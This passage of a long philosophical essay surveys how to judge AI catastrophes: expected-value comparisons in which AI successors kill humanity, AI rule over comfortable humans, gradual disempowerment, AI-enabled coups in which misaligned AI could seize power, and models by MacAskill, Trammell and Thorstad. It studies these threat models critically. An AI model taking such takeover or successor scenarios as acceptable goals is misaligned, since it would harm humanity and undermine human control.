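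The choice between the buttons doesn't depend on the 70%. Even if the successors' future were worth nothing, the successor button would have an expected value of 0.90, against 0.85 for the collapse button. The collapse button would have the higher expected value only if the successors' future were worth less than −0.5, which means a great deal of misery. Pressman says he would press the collapse button if the AI were a paperclipper, but his own numbers would support that choice only if a paperclipper were much worse than nothing, or if the collapsed world were worth more than a third of a full future.

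The 70% does affect how much risk one should accept. If the successors' future is worthless, the buttons are equally good when the chance that AI kills everyone is 15%. If it is 70% as good as ours, they are equally good when that chance is 50%. So a person who is confident that the successors will have good lives could justify taking a 50% risk of killing everyone on Earth.

Many people will object to how the calculation treats killing. The missing 30% reflects only how much less valuable the successors' civilisation would be than ours. It includes no penalty for the deaths, and eight billion murders make almost no difference to a total of 10³⁴ years of life. Pressman agrees that deliberately causing this outcome would be an atrocity, but he treats the 10% as an unavoidable risk of building advanced AI.

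Some moral views distinguish between harm that people intend and harm that they merely foresee. In a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Vredenburgh applies that distinction to a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope that an AI accident will turn the public in favour of a ban. Such a regulator would be using the victims as a mere means, but someone who presses the successor button would not, since their plan doesn't need anyone to die. A more relevant objection seems to be that 0.07 of the 0.97 comes from the good lives of the killers, and the people who would die never agreed to the trade. But even without the 0.07, the successor button scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.85.

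Anyone who prefers the collapse button on these numbers has to believe that humanity's survival has a value that good lives elsewhere can't replace, or that building the thing that kills everyone is worse than failing to prevent a war. The calculation leaves out both ideas, so it isn't evidence against them. The numbers are also open to doubt. For example, the successor button includes no chance of nuclear war, though one could break out while companies are building advanced AI.

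### Comfortable humans under AI rule

In the comfortable future, AI systems run the world permanently, but nobody has to die. Cappelen and colleagues wouldn't count this as a failure as long as people kept their autonomy. Their view is somewhat plausible, because most people who have ever lived had no say in how their rulers governed them, yet few of us would conclude that their lives were worthless or that humanity had failed before democracy.

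It can be hard to tell whether people have kept their autonomy, though. Pressman discusses *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella in which a superintelligent AI called CelestAI uploads people into a virtual world, where they live as cartoon ponies. It creates new friends for each of them, and these friends are people whose lives matter as much as anyone's. The ponies do as they please, but CelestAI has arranged all their options. Pressman thinks it matters most that nobody feels confined or coerced, because causes outside our control shape all our choices anyway. Someone who thinks autonomy requires more than feeling free would say the ponies have lost theirs.

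A more practical worry is that the comfort won't last if people have no power to insist on it. Pressman finds it hard to believe that economically useless humans would get to keep a disproportionate share of the world's wealth. One reader replied that the share would be tiny by the standards of an AI civilisation spread across space. Even the whole Earth would be a small part of its resources, the reader argued, and taking it from humans wouldn't be worth it if doing so destabilised AI society by as little as 0.001%. This might be true once the AI systems had spread to other stars. Before that, they would need land and energy on Earth, so leaving it to humans would mean giving up a much larger share of the resources they could use.

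The people in this future also have to be comfortable. Cappelen and colleagues don't require this, so by their definition free people with wretched lives would have survived. Vredenburgh would count very low wellbeing as a failure too, because AI systems might leave humans so few resources that the result was as bad as extinction.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone taking it by force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because the systems have never had to run without them. In the United States, for example, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%.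 Farmers, shippers and baristas provide coffee because they earn money by doing so, and customers can buy it because they earn money too.

If AI can do the same work more cheaply, most of the income from that work stops going to workers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Fewer people train for jobs they expect machines to take, so employers need the machines even more. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse any of this. This can all happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual systems won't be enough, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

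Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways humans could end up economically disempowered. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs in a world that looks rich. Almost everyone would agree that this is a failure. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off thanks to investments, redistribution or a basic income, but steadily lose influence over the economy. Eventually almost all economic activity might go into vast computations that humans can't understand and have no use for. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss too, even if nobody's life gets worse, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends.

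Whether Kulveit and colleagues are right about relative disempowerment depends a lot on the computations. If these include billions of minds with good lives, humans have lost control but the world as a whole may be doing very well. If the computations include no conscious minds, nearly everything that could have been valuable is missing, although humans are as prosperous as before. Kulveit and colleagues stipulate that the goals are irrelevant to humans, which leaves open whether they are good for anyone else.

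Humanity might also shrink without coming close to extinction. Pressman points to American horses, whose population peaked at about 26.5 million around 1920, as motor vehicles were replacing them, and had fallen to 6.7 million by 2023. The same proportional fall would return the human population of the United States to its 1906 level.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would let things get that far. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe in them without meaningful opposition. He argues that real people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back. They might even do so before the technology arrived, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate,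 and answer that the economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, and that AI could give states enough influence over culture to make coordination harder. Their answer explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it usually would.

Jedlička's objection is mostly about how likely gradual disempowerment is, but it also matters for whether a given decline counts as failure. If people in a disempowered society can still organise and take back control, they haven't lost it permanently.

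### When did the failure happen?

Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, "the point where we failed". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh argues that there may be no such point. She calls a risk decisive if it involves an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or does irreparable damage to humanity's prospects. Her example is a superintelligence that sets out to make paperclips and takes control of one system after another, unchecked. She calls a risk accumulative if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

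Her main example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda and fake evidence have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, and surveillance has become routine in democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't restore order because people no longer trust what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

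The decisive change may have come years before the cyberattack, when society became too fragile to withstand it, or afterwards, when the wars ended any hope of recovery. A healthier society might have restored power after the attack and carried on. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how fragile is too fragile, leaving such thresholds for other work to set. She lists as an open question what warning signs would show that a society is near one.

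Vredenburgh explains why even people watching closely might not see the threshold. Before the financial crisis, banks spent decades reducing the cash they held in reserve. For a long time this did no visible harm, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing prompted stricter rules. AI could make society fragile in the same way. Each new system adds very little risk and brings real benefits, and the threshold is probably vague, so deploying one more never seems to matter.

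Gradual disempowerment is even harder to assign a date to, because it might never lead to a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. In the relative version of disempowerment, economic statistics might be excellent throughout.

The expected-value definition can give a date for a gradual catastrophe, but only after some arbitrary choices. The definition applies to events, so the date depends on what counts as one event. If humanity loses its influence in fifty steps that each remove 2% of the original value of the future, none of the early steps is close to an existential catastrophe. One can instead treat the whole decline so far as a single event. In the dictatorship example, the future is worth 100 under human control and 5 without it.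 If the chance of humans keeping or regaining control falls steadily from 100% in 2030 to zero in 2130, half of the future's expected value is gone by about 2083. If a catastrophe has to destroy 90% of that value, it happens around 2125, more than forty years later. Anyone hoping to prevent it would need to act well before either date, while the chance of recovery was still high and nothing looked like a catastrophe.

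### A small group seizes power

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Even dictators now have to rely on other people to fight for them and run the government. If AI systems could do those jobs, a ruler would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse.

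If the group went on to rule the whole world, humans would still be in charge in a sense, and Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment leaves room for this view. Some people might therefore prefer this outcome to rule by AI. A human ruler has human needs and feelings, and may well want to be remembered for a flourishing world. But nearly everyone else would have lost all influence, and the whole future would depend on the character of a few people who were willing to stage a coup. Past tyrannies had to keep enough people fed and cooperative to run the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limit might disappear if AI did the work. The regime might also outlast its ruler if the AI systems kept following the old instructions.

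A human coup might not keep AI from taking over. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant suggested that if AI systems conquered a country for someone and then handed over the power, this would be evidence that alignment was working. But the participant also thought that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI systems with the takeover and couldn't easily use other humans to keep those systems in check. If so, a higher chance of an attempted coup mostly reduces the chance that nobody takes over, rather than the chance that AI does.

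### A permanent ban on superintelligence

Humanity could also decide never to build superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a way to survive, provided the ban protects people for thousands of years. A mild ban might allow AI at roughly its current level and forbid anything more powerful, though the exact limit would be hard to define. A stricter ban might forbid all machine learning, and the most radical would forbid artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. To enforce a ban, countries could sign a treaty like the one on chemical weapons or monitor the special chips that AI developers need. A strong taboo might also develop, like the one against human cloning.

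By most ordinary standards, a ban on superintelligence would be a success, since nobody would have died and people could go on arguing, voting and having children. But if many other advances depend on superintelligence, a ban might come close to the permanent halt to technology that Bostrom counted as an existential disaster. It would most disappoint people who hope that advanced AI will cure ageing. Pressman says that this hope motivates much of the community that worries about AI, and that giving it up means facing an ordinary death from old age.

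How good a ban is also depends on the alternative. Suppose building superintelligence has an 80% chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 20% chance of leading to something worth 0. The expected value of building it is 80, so a permanent ban is better only if the world without superintelligence is worth more than 80. People who mainly want their descendants to live much as we do might value that world at 95. People who think the value of the future lies in settling other galaxies might value it close to zero if they doubt that humans could do that without superintelligence.

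A ban might also fail to keep humans in control. Pressman notes that countries could lose their populations to autonomous weapons and cheap machine labour without anyone building a superintelligence, and the argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires only incremental progress. Vredenburgh similarly argues that even if scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI, the systems they do build could spread through every institution and weaken them all. The strictest bans avoid some of these problems, but a government that could stop everyone on Earth from writing programs would need enormous powers of surveillance, which it could abuse to become a permanent tyranny.

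A ban on superintelligence that lasts a thousand years is not necessarily permanent. If people can lift it when they know how to build superintelligence safely, they have only delayed part of the future, though this leaves open how much is lost by waiting.

### Vast suffering and recoverable disasters

In all these cases people can argue about whether survival or control matters more, but some futures would be terrible even if humans had both. Suppose people stay in charge and build a trillion digital minds to work for them. Of these minds, 99% are happy and 1% are in constant agony, which is ten times as intense as the others' happiness. If each happy mind adds 1 to total welfare and each mind in agony subtracts 10, every hundred minds contribute 99 − 10 = 89, compared with 100 if all were happy. By the standard of total welfare, this future is nearly as good as it could be, even though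 ten billion minds are in agony, more than the number of humans alive today.

People who think happiness can make up for suffering will call this future a success that needs some improvement. Others think no amount of happiness for one mind can justify the torture of another, so they will call it a monstrous failure and might even prefer that the digital minds had never existed. It makes little difference to this argument that the minds are digital, as long as they can suffer, though nobody knows whether they could. But it is inconsistent to assume that machines are conscious when counting their happiness and not when counting their suffering. If there is an 80% chance that AI successors would be conscious, as Pressman estimates, then there is an 80% chance that their misery would matter as well as their happiness.

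The opposite problem arises with a disaster that kills millions but leaves civilisation able to recover, which Bostrom would call endurable. Eight million deaths would be about 0.1% of the world's population, and if the survivors rebuilt, the loss would barely change the expected value of the next million years. Critics of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis can point out that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that those societies were much less connected than ours, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can spread around the world. But most of the systems the pandemic disrupted recovered, so it is better evidence that crises spread than that recovery fails.

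If humanity recovers from an AI disaster, the disaster might even improve its chances of surviving. Cappelen and colleagues think that a serious AI accident is more likely than calm reflection to persuade the world to ban dangerous research. If long-term survival is the standard, an accident that killed millions but led to an effective ban could count as good news. Vredenburgh finds it hard to turn this into an acceptable plan. The accident would have to be bad enough to change policy but not to end civilisation, and officials who deliberately let it happen would be using its victims as a means to an end. She concludes that if decent officials refuse to do this, humanity's survival will largely depend on luck.

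### The outcomes judged by four standards

The table compares these futures on four standards. An outcome passes on human survival if humans continue to exist, and on human control if people in general can still steer their future. It passes on total welfare if it keeps at least half the value of a good future, counting every being that can feel. It passes on extreme suffering if it doesn't involve vast or lasting agony. The last two rows are not contested, but they show how an outcome can pass some standards and fail others.

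| Outcome | Human survival | Human control | Total welfare | Avoidance of extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI successors kill everyone and have good lives | Fails | Fails | Passes if their future is 70% as good | Passes if the killing is quick |
| AI rules over comfortable humans | Passes | Fails | Depends on what the AI does elsewhere | Passes unless digital minds suffer |
| Gradual disempowerment, humans stay well off | Passes | Fails | Depends on whether the AI economy includes good lives | Passes unless digital minds suffer |
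| Gradual disempowerment, humans can't meet basic needs | Fails if everyone eventually dies | Fails | Depends on whether the AI economy includes good lives | Fails if billions starve |
| A small group seizes power for good | Passes | Fails for nearly everyone | Depends on the rulers | Depends on the rulers |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Passes | Passes if the enforcers stay accountable | Disputed | Passes unless the ban leads to tyranny |
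| Humans in charge, vast numbers of digital minds in agony | Passes | Passes | Fails if the agony outweighs enough of the happiness | Fails |
| Disaster kills millions, civilisation recovers | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, though many victims may suffer terribly |
| A paperclipper kills everyone | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes if the killing is quick |
| AI kills everyone and fills the universe with minds in agony | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

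Only the last outcome fails all four standards regardless of the details. Gradual disempowerment can also fail all four, if people starve to extinction and the AI economy contains no good lives to compensate. The paperclipper, probably the best-known story of AI catastrophe, does not fail all four, because if everyone dies quickly, nobody is left to suffer. The recoverable disaster passes all four, though people would still have good reason to prevent it.

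## A model of survival and the quality of the future

Several of these imagined futures pass one standard and fail another, which makes it harder to decide where to put limited time and money. A single scale would help. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Phil Trammell, offers one in Forethought's supplement to the essay series *Better Futures*. Its model has two quantities. Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of almost no value. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that catastrophe, as a share of how good the future could be.

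### How the model works

On their scale, the extinction of all Earth-originating life is worth 0 and a "best feasible future" is worth 1. The best feasible future isn't perfect. It sits at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, so there is one chance in ten thousand of anything better. MacAskill and Trammell assume that almost all the value at stake lies in the far future, so they leave out whatever happens before 2100. They also assume that nobody can now affect the risk of catastrophe in later centuries. That risk reduces the payoff from a higher S and from a higher F by the same proportion, so it drops out of the comparison. This leaves

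$$EV \approx S \times F$$

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which MacAskill says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible, while leaving the 20% risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%.

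In general, certain survival adds (1 − S)F and perfect quality adds S(1 − F), so the ratio between the two problems is

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{(1-S)F}$$

The two problems are the same size when S(1 − F) = (1 − S)F, which simplifies to S = F. So by this formula, the quality problem is larger only if F is lower than S.

| S | F | Points gained from certain survival | Points gained from perfect quality | Ratio |
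|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.47 |

The first four rows use values that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable. The last row is for people who think AI will almost certainly destroy everything of value. MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for them in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a forum post introducing the series. But it fails only when the risk is extremely high. If F is 10%, quality is still a problem nine times as large as survival, even when the chance of survival is only 50%.

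### What counts as surviving

The names "Surviving" and "Flourishing" are a little misleading. A future counts as survival unless its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, regardless of who lives in it. If AI successors killed every human and built a civilisation 70% as good as the best feasible one, that would count as survival with a fairly high level of flourishing. If AI filled the universe with minds in agony, the value would be far below zero, so that would technically count as survival too, with a very low F. MacAskill does class risks of vast suffering under Flourishing.

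The ratio also depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose that half of the surviving futures in the 80% and 10% example are tyrannies worth only 0.5% of the best feasible future, so the other half average 19.5%. On Greaves's definition by expected value, these tyrannies would be existential catastrophes, because they destroy more than 90% of the expected value of 8%. If we count them as failures to survive, S falls to 40%, F rises to 19.5%, and the ratio drops from 36 to less than 3, even though no future has become better or worse. So some of the 72 points come from preventing outcomes that many people already have in mind when they talk about existential risk. One participant in *Discussion Thread*, a 2025 forum debate on the same choice, thought that work on existential risk from AI was almost all about improving futures in which "we" survive.

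The model assumes that F is positive. If F were −5%, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −4% to −5%. A reader of MacAskill's forum post thought a negative F was a real possibility, because most wild animals may have bad lives and future digital minds may suffer. MacAskill replied that wild animals would be a tiny share of the future population, since the Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth and digital minds could use the rest. His reply answers the worry about animals but makes the worry about digital minds more important.

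S and F may also not be independent. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, while in the badly run one, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. F still averages 10% and the risk still averages 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, because 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95. The expected value of the future they save is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average.

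A commenter objected that competition may cause much of the danger from AI and much of human progress, so a world that needs saving might be a promising one. MacAskill doubted that the past benefits of competition would carry over to a world with advanced AI, though he was torn about whether power should be centralised. The invented numbers show how a correlation would matter, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

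### Why Flourishing might be low

MacAskill argues for a low F because only a narrow range of possible futures would be very good, and people may not aim for them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. They argue that even this world could lack most of the value it might have had.

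A future that seems good might be too small. If value grows with the number of good lives, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times more than one solar system. Its inhabitants might also have the wrong idea of a good life. A rich culture of friendship and discovery wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss if only pleasure matters, but if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a universe of blissful machines lacks nearly everything of value. People might also own digital minds and treat them much worse than they should, or give them the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

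Suffering is another example. In the earlier case of a trillion digital minds, the happiness and agony of every hundred minds added up to 99 − 10 = 89. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. The total is then 99 − 40 = 59 with a weight of 4, and 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than extinction, with a weight of 10.

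Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many such factors. If there are ten and a future scores 80% on each, the product is about 11%. Averaging the factors would give 80%, so the result depends heavily on the choice to multiply. Multiplying is plausible for some factors, since a vast population adds nothing good if nobody in it has a life worth living. It is less plausible for others, such as variety, since a world with too little variety might be somewhat worse without losing most of its value.

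They also appeal to history. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. Today, people keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year. These examples are good evidence that a society can overlook a terrible wrong, but weaker evidence that F is as low as 10%, because a terrible wrong can still leave much of a society's value intact.

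Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think it unlikely that most people will come to accept the right moral view and act on it, even with superintelligent advisers. In *Convergence and Compromise*, they argue that present moral agreement is largely about means. Money, health and education help people whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or something else, so people who disagree about wellbeing can still support the same policies. But a civilisation that can design new kinds of minds will have to choose between theories of wellbeing.

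A minority with the right values might still get much of what it wants through trade, for example by giving up influence on Earth in exchange for control of distant galaxies that few others care about. But a reader of the essay pointed out in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion with Moorhouse in April 2026, that by the essay's own account serious obstacles to such trade remain, and that threats to destroy what others value could use up most of the gains.

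### Moral views that are easier to satisfy

The model's percentages are defined by choices between gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one future more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than getting the second for certain. An F of 10% therefore means that surviving, with whatever future follows, is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would immediately refuse that gamble. If they still refused after thinking it over, their F would be higher than 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious in these terms.

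Forethought calls a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures are close to the best on that view, and "fussy" if not. A view can be easygoing because it puts an upper limit on value. For example, suppose the value of a future in which n billion people live well at any one time is n/(n + 1). One billion people then reach half the limit, and the hundred billion in the common-sense utopia reach 99% of it. If 90% of surviving futures are that good and the rest are worthless, F is about 89%. With S at 80%, survival is then about twice as big a problem as quality.

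But an upper limit isn't enough to make a view easygoing. If reaching half the maximum took a galaxy full of people rather than one billion, the common-sense utopia would again be worth almost nothing by comparison. And if a view limits how much happiness counts but not how much suffering counts, a small share of miserable lives could make a very large future bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is surprisingly hard to specify an easygoing view, and that most plausible views are fussy.

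Moorhouse was more accommodating in the 2026 discussion. He thought a person could coherently want their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant, without caring how much good the rest contains. Many people probably want something close to this, and F would be high if they could count on getting it. A person-affecting view that counts only people now alive might also make F high, because a common-sense utopia that arrived soon enough could give them most of what they hope for.

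Moorhouse also warned that a small percentage need not mean a bleak future. A world worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still have far more joy and freedom than ours. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, quality could safely be ignored if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. In the model, nearly every future that counts as surviving would then be excellent, and F would be close to 100%.

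### Whether anyone can raise it

Nobody can gain all 72 points, so where a year's work would do more good depends not only on the size of each problem but also on how many people already work on it and how much progress extra effort brings. MacAskill and Trammell guess that quality is about 100 times the bigger problem, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They suggest that the last two cancel out, which would give quality priority by a factor of about 100, but they claim only that its priority is at least roughly comparable to that of survival. This caution makes sense. If S is 65% and F is 50%, quality is only 1.9 times the bigger problem. If it is also 10 times more neglected but 100 times harder to make progress on, its priority relative to survival is 1.9 × 10 / 100 = 0.19, which puts survival about five times ahead.

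MacAskill and Trammell expect the quality of the future to be more neglected than survival, mainly because people badly want to live. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, so by their calculation Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to lower the chance of everyone in the country dying by 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone would pay to stop people thousands of years from now from making a subtle moral mistake. But MacAskill and Trammell recognise that this lack of concern also makes quality harder to work on. Reducing existential risk may only require telling people about a danger they already want to avoid, while improving the far future may require persuading them to care about something new, sometimes against their own interests. A company can fund alignment research by itself, but it can't give AI systems legal rights or decide who owns other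 solar systems. Work on quality may also take so long to have an effect that superintelligence arrives first.

MacAskill is somewhat encouraged by the history of AI safety, a field that he once thought was nearly hopeless and that now has dozens of organisations. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether this work had made anyone safer. The history shows that a neglected field can become able to use money and talent, but the claim about tractability needs evidence that the field has lowered the risk.

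Later generations might also correct our mistakes, since they will know more than we do. If they are likely to, F is already high. Suppose they eventually reach a future worth 90% if they can correct the mistakes and 5% if they can't. If S is 80%, F matches it only when the chance of correction is about 88%. If that chance is 50%, F is 47.5%, and quality is still more than four times as big a problem as survival.

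The usual reply is that there may not be time for corrections. *Against Maxipok* warns that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the first wave of space settlement could claim essentially all the resources humanity can ever reach. However, this danger gives people today a reason to work on the quality of the future only if they can influence what gets locked in or delay the lock-in.

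The most awkward problem is disagreement about which futures would be better. Almost everyone wants to prevent extinction, but a change that one group considers an improvement can be a catastrophe to another. Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who think a great future would have to be radically different. Both groups could work hard on F and undo each other's efforts.

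People who agree on values may still disagree about which risks to take. MacAskill argues that if value grows in proportion to resources, some real chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed decent one. He concludes that the danger of a bad ruler is not a great argument against autocracy outside our solar system, though he himself strongly leans towards liberal, decentralised government.

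### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a stage from which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Society can aim for this stage without first choosing a final destination, just as lost hikers can climb to higher ground and look around. He contrasts this approach with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and heads for it, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. His provisional list of what a viatopia might have includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures still open, and debate in which better arguments win out.

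In a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. On his 2025 numbers, our own society is at about 8%. But a society with a 55% chance of a future worth 95% of the best outcome and a 45% chance of extinction would qualify, with an expected value of about 52%. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a viatopia has very low catastrophic risk. Applying the definition also requires knowing how likely the possible futures are and how good each would be, and viatopia was supposed to let people act without that knowledge.

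In practice, people would have to steer by the list. It rules out some options, such as the strong world government from the example against maxipok, which would close off too many futures. But that government would also bring the very low risk that is on the list, and MacAskill doesn't say how much risk is worth accepting to keep options open. The same problem arises with his own example of a question that protopianism can't answer, which is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, because abundance and low risk are both on the list.

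Several people who replied to the essay had related doubts. David Mathers asked why we should be better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. The comparison to hikers is a partial answer, since high ground is useful for reaching many destinations. Mathers also noticed that the list doesn't mention concentration of power. Wei Dai pointed out that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better, and thought that a viatopia might need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy.

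Another commenter, Simon, suggested that well-regulated markets could be a viatopia. Ord replied that an efficient market outcome can be wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion, and Simon agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution. Simon also asked for examples of where viatopians and protopians would act differently, since protopians would probably work on the items on the list anyway.

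Tristan Katz objected to offering any positive vision of the transition to superintelligence, arguing that the priority should be to delay it. People who accept both a low F and the case for a pause can still disagree about when to pause. In the 2026 discussion with Moorhouse, one participant wanted to pause AI immediately, to gain time for work on moral philosophy and on how AI systems should reason about it. Another preferred an international pause in two years, because by then AI could help with that work, which might make the pause ten times as useful.

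## Models that compare risks across time

The dangers of later centuries cancel out in MacAskill and Trammell's comparison of survival and quality, but they matter a great deal for estimating the value of surviving this century and for deciding how long to wait for safer AI.

### A risk that returns every century

Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and in every century, forever, there is a 20% chance that humanity goes extinct and gets nothing more. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes this model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving the first century, a 0.8² chance of surviving the first two, and so on, so the future is worth

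$$v(0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots) = v \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4v$$

For any constant risk r per century, the value is v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose someone eliminates this century's risk but can't affect later centuries. Humanity gets this century for certain, which is worth v, and then faces the same future as before, which is worth 4v. The total is 5v, so eliminating the risk adds only v.

Making this century safe adds the same value however high the risk is. If the risk is 1% per century, it raises the value of the future from 99v to 100v. With a lower risk, humanity is less likely to need saving but has a longer future to lose, and the two effects cancel out. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high: 0.05v if it starts at 20% and 0.5v if it starts at 2%. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that across a range of assumptions, high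 estimates of existential risk make work to reduce it less important, although many people who do that work cite such estimates to show its importance.

A century of life for billions of people is still worth a lot, and the model may be too pessimistic about later centuries. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as this one, because there are more people and they live better, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v at 20% risk per century and 495v at 2%, where v is the value of this century. Growth therefore makes reducing risk more valuable, but far more so for people who think the risk is low. Without growth, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century from now on would add only about 0.56v if the risk started at 20%.

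These results are hard to reconcile with a well-known calculation by Bostrom (2013). He estimated that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023) replies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this is a reduction in the total risk over ten million centuries. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. If the risk is now 20% per century, this seemingly tiny improvement would require reducing it by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

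Removing one danger is also worth less when others remain. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their three models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, which raises the cost to $7,100 to $20,000. If the money lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

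### The time of perils

Eliminating this century's risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when they first acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that some learn to control it. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century from then on. At the end of this century, the remaining future is worth v × 0.999/0.001 = 999v, so survival is worth 1,000v including this century. With a 20% risk, the expected value today is 0.8 × 1,000v = 800v. Eliminating this century's risk raises it to 1,000v, a gain of 200v, compared with a gain of v under constant risk.

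But this requires the danger to end soon and the later risk to be very low. The table applies Thorstad's formula to completely removing this century's 20% risk.

| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20v | 200v | 2,000v |
| 2 | 16v | 160v | 1,600v |
| 5 | 9v | 83v | 820v |
| 20 | 1.3v | 3.9v | 30v |
| 50 | 1v | 1v | 1v |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterwards, because humanity almost certainly won't get there.

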